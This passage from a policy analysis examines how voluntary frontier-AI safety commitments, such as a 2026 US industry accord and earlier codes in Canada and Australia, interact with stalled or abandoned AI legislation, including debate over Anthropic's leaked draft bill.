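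Miotti and Wasil objected in 2023 that scaling policies presume a model is safe until someone shows it is dangerous. This is also where that criticism is now strongest. Anthropic's draft would write the presumption into federal law for the most important decision, because a model could go ahead unless the government could show an imminent disaster. The FRONTIER Act's audits and reports do not by themselves reverse the presumption either.

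AI safety advocates criticised the leaked draft so strongly that Anthropic agreed to revise it within days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Publication helped the critics, as Christiano had expected it would with company policies, although Anthropic had not planned to publish the draft.

### The accord as a reason to wait

Trump uses the companies' conduct as an argument against new rules. At the September meeting he praised their "tremendous self-policing" and said it would be very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which the president still opposes.

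This shows how the accord could forestall a law, but it has not done so yet, and it cannot have caused a deadlock that existed before it. Two weeks before the meeting, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress lacked a consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by 17 September.

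The accord's supporters disagree about what should come next. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to legislation, and considering a rule does not oblige the government to adopt one.

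On 19 November, three House members from both parties published an outline of a broad AI safety law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They evidently still see a need for a law despite the accord, although releasing an outline is much easier than passing a bill.

Better evidence will be available soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The deadline for hiring auditors falls three days earlier, and the other promises come due by the end of the month. Members drafting new bills will know whether the companies met these modest deadlines. A missed deadline would help those who want a law. If all six companies hire auditors, opponents can say that the voluntary approach is working, though there will not yet be an audit report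 to test the claim.

### Canada and Australia

Governments in Canada and Australia also introduced voluntary AI measures while preparing laws, and in both countries the planned law failed to arrive.

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, in a bill that also covered privacy. In September 2023 it published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, to apply until the law was ready. Companies that signed the code promised to assess and reduce risks, monitor their systems and be open about how they worked. The code also called on developers of publicly available systems to arrange third-party audits before release.

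The government kept pursuing the law after the code was introduced. Two months later, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent Parliament detailed amendments that added duties for general-purpose AI systems. But the bill moved slowly. Critics complained that ministers had consulted too few people and left too much of the substance to later regulations, and the disputes over privacy also delayed the AI provisions. The bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025.

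The government that won the election in April 2025 did not bring the bill back. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted to emphasize economic benefits more and regulation less. Parliamentary delay and this change in priorities are enough to explain the outcome, even if the code had no effect. The code may have made it easier to go without a law, since ministers could say that Canada had some rules for advanced AI, but there is little evidence that this affected their decision.

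Australia offers a closer comparison between voluntary and mandatory terms. In September 2024 its government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", and on the same day proposed ten mandatory ones for high-risk uses. The first nine were nearly the same in both and covered matters such as risk management, testing, human control and record-keeping. The tenth voluntary guardrail asked organisations to consult the people their systems affected, while the tenth mandatory one would have required them to assess and certify their compliance.

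The mandatory guardrails then lost political support. Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed them, left the cabinet after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until officials had checked whether existing laws covered the risks. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute instead.

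By then the government had also replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance built around six practices. The standard had been useful to companies partly because it let them prepare for the law, so it became less useful as the law became less likely. This is the reverse of forestalling, because the loss of the law weakened the voluntary measure.

The Australian case also shows that similar wording can be misleading evidence of influence. The same government wrote the voluntary standard and the proposed mandatory guardrails, and published them together. Nine of the ten guardrails closely matched the standard, so if Parliament had passed them, the law would have looked like a clear example of anchoring.
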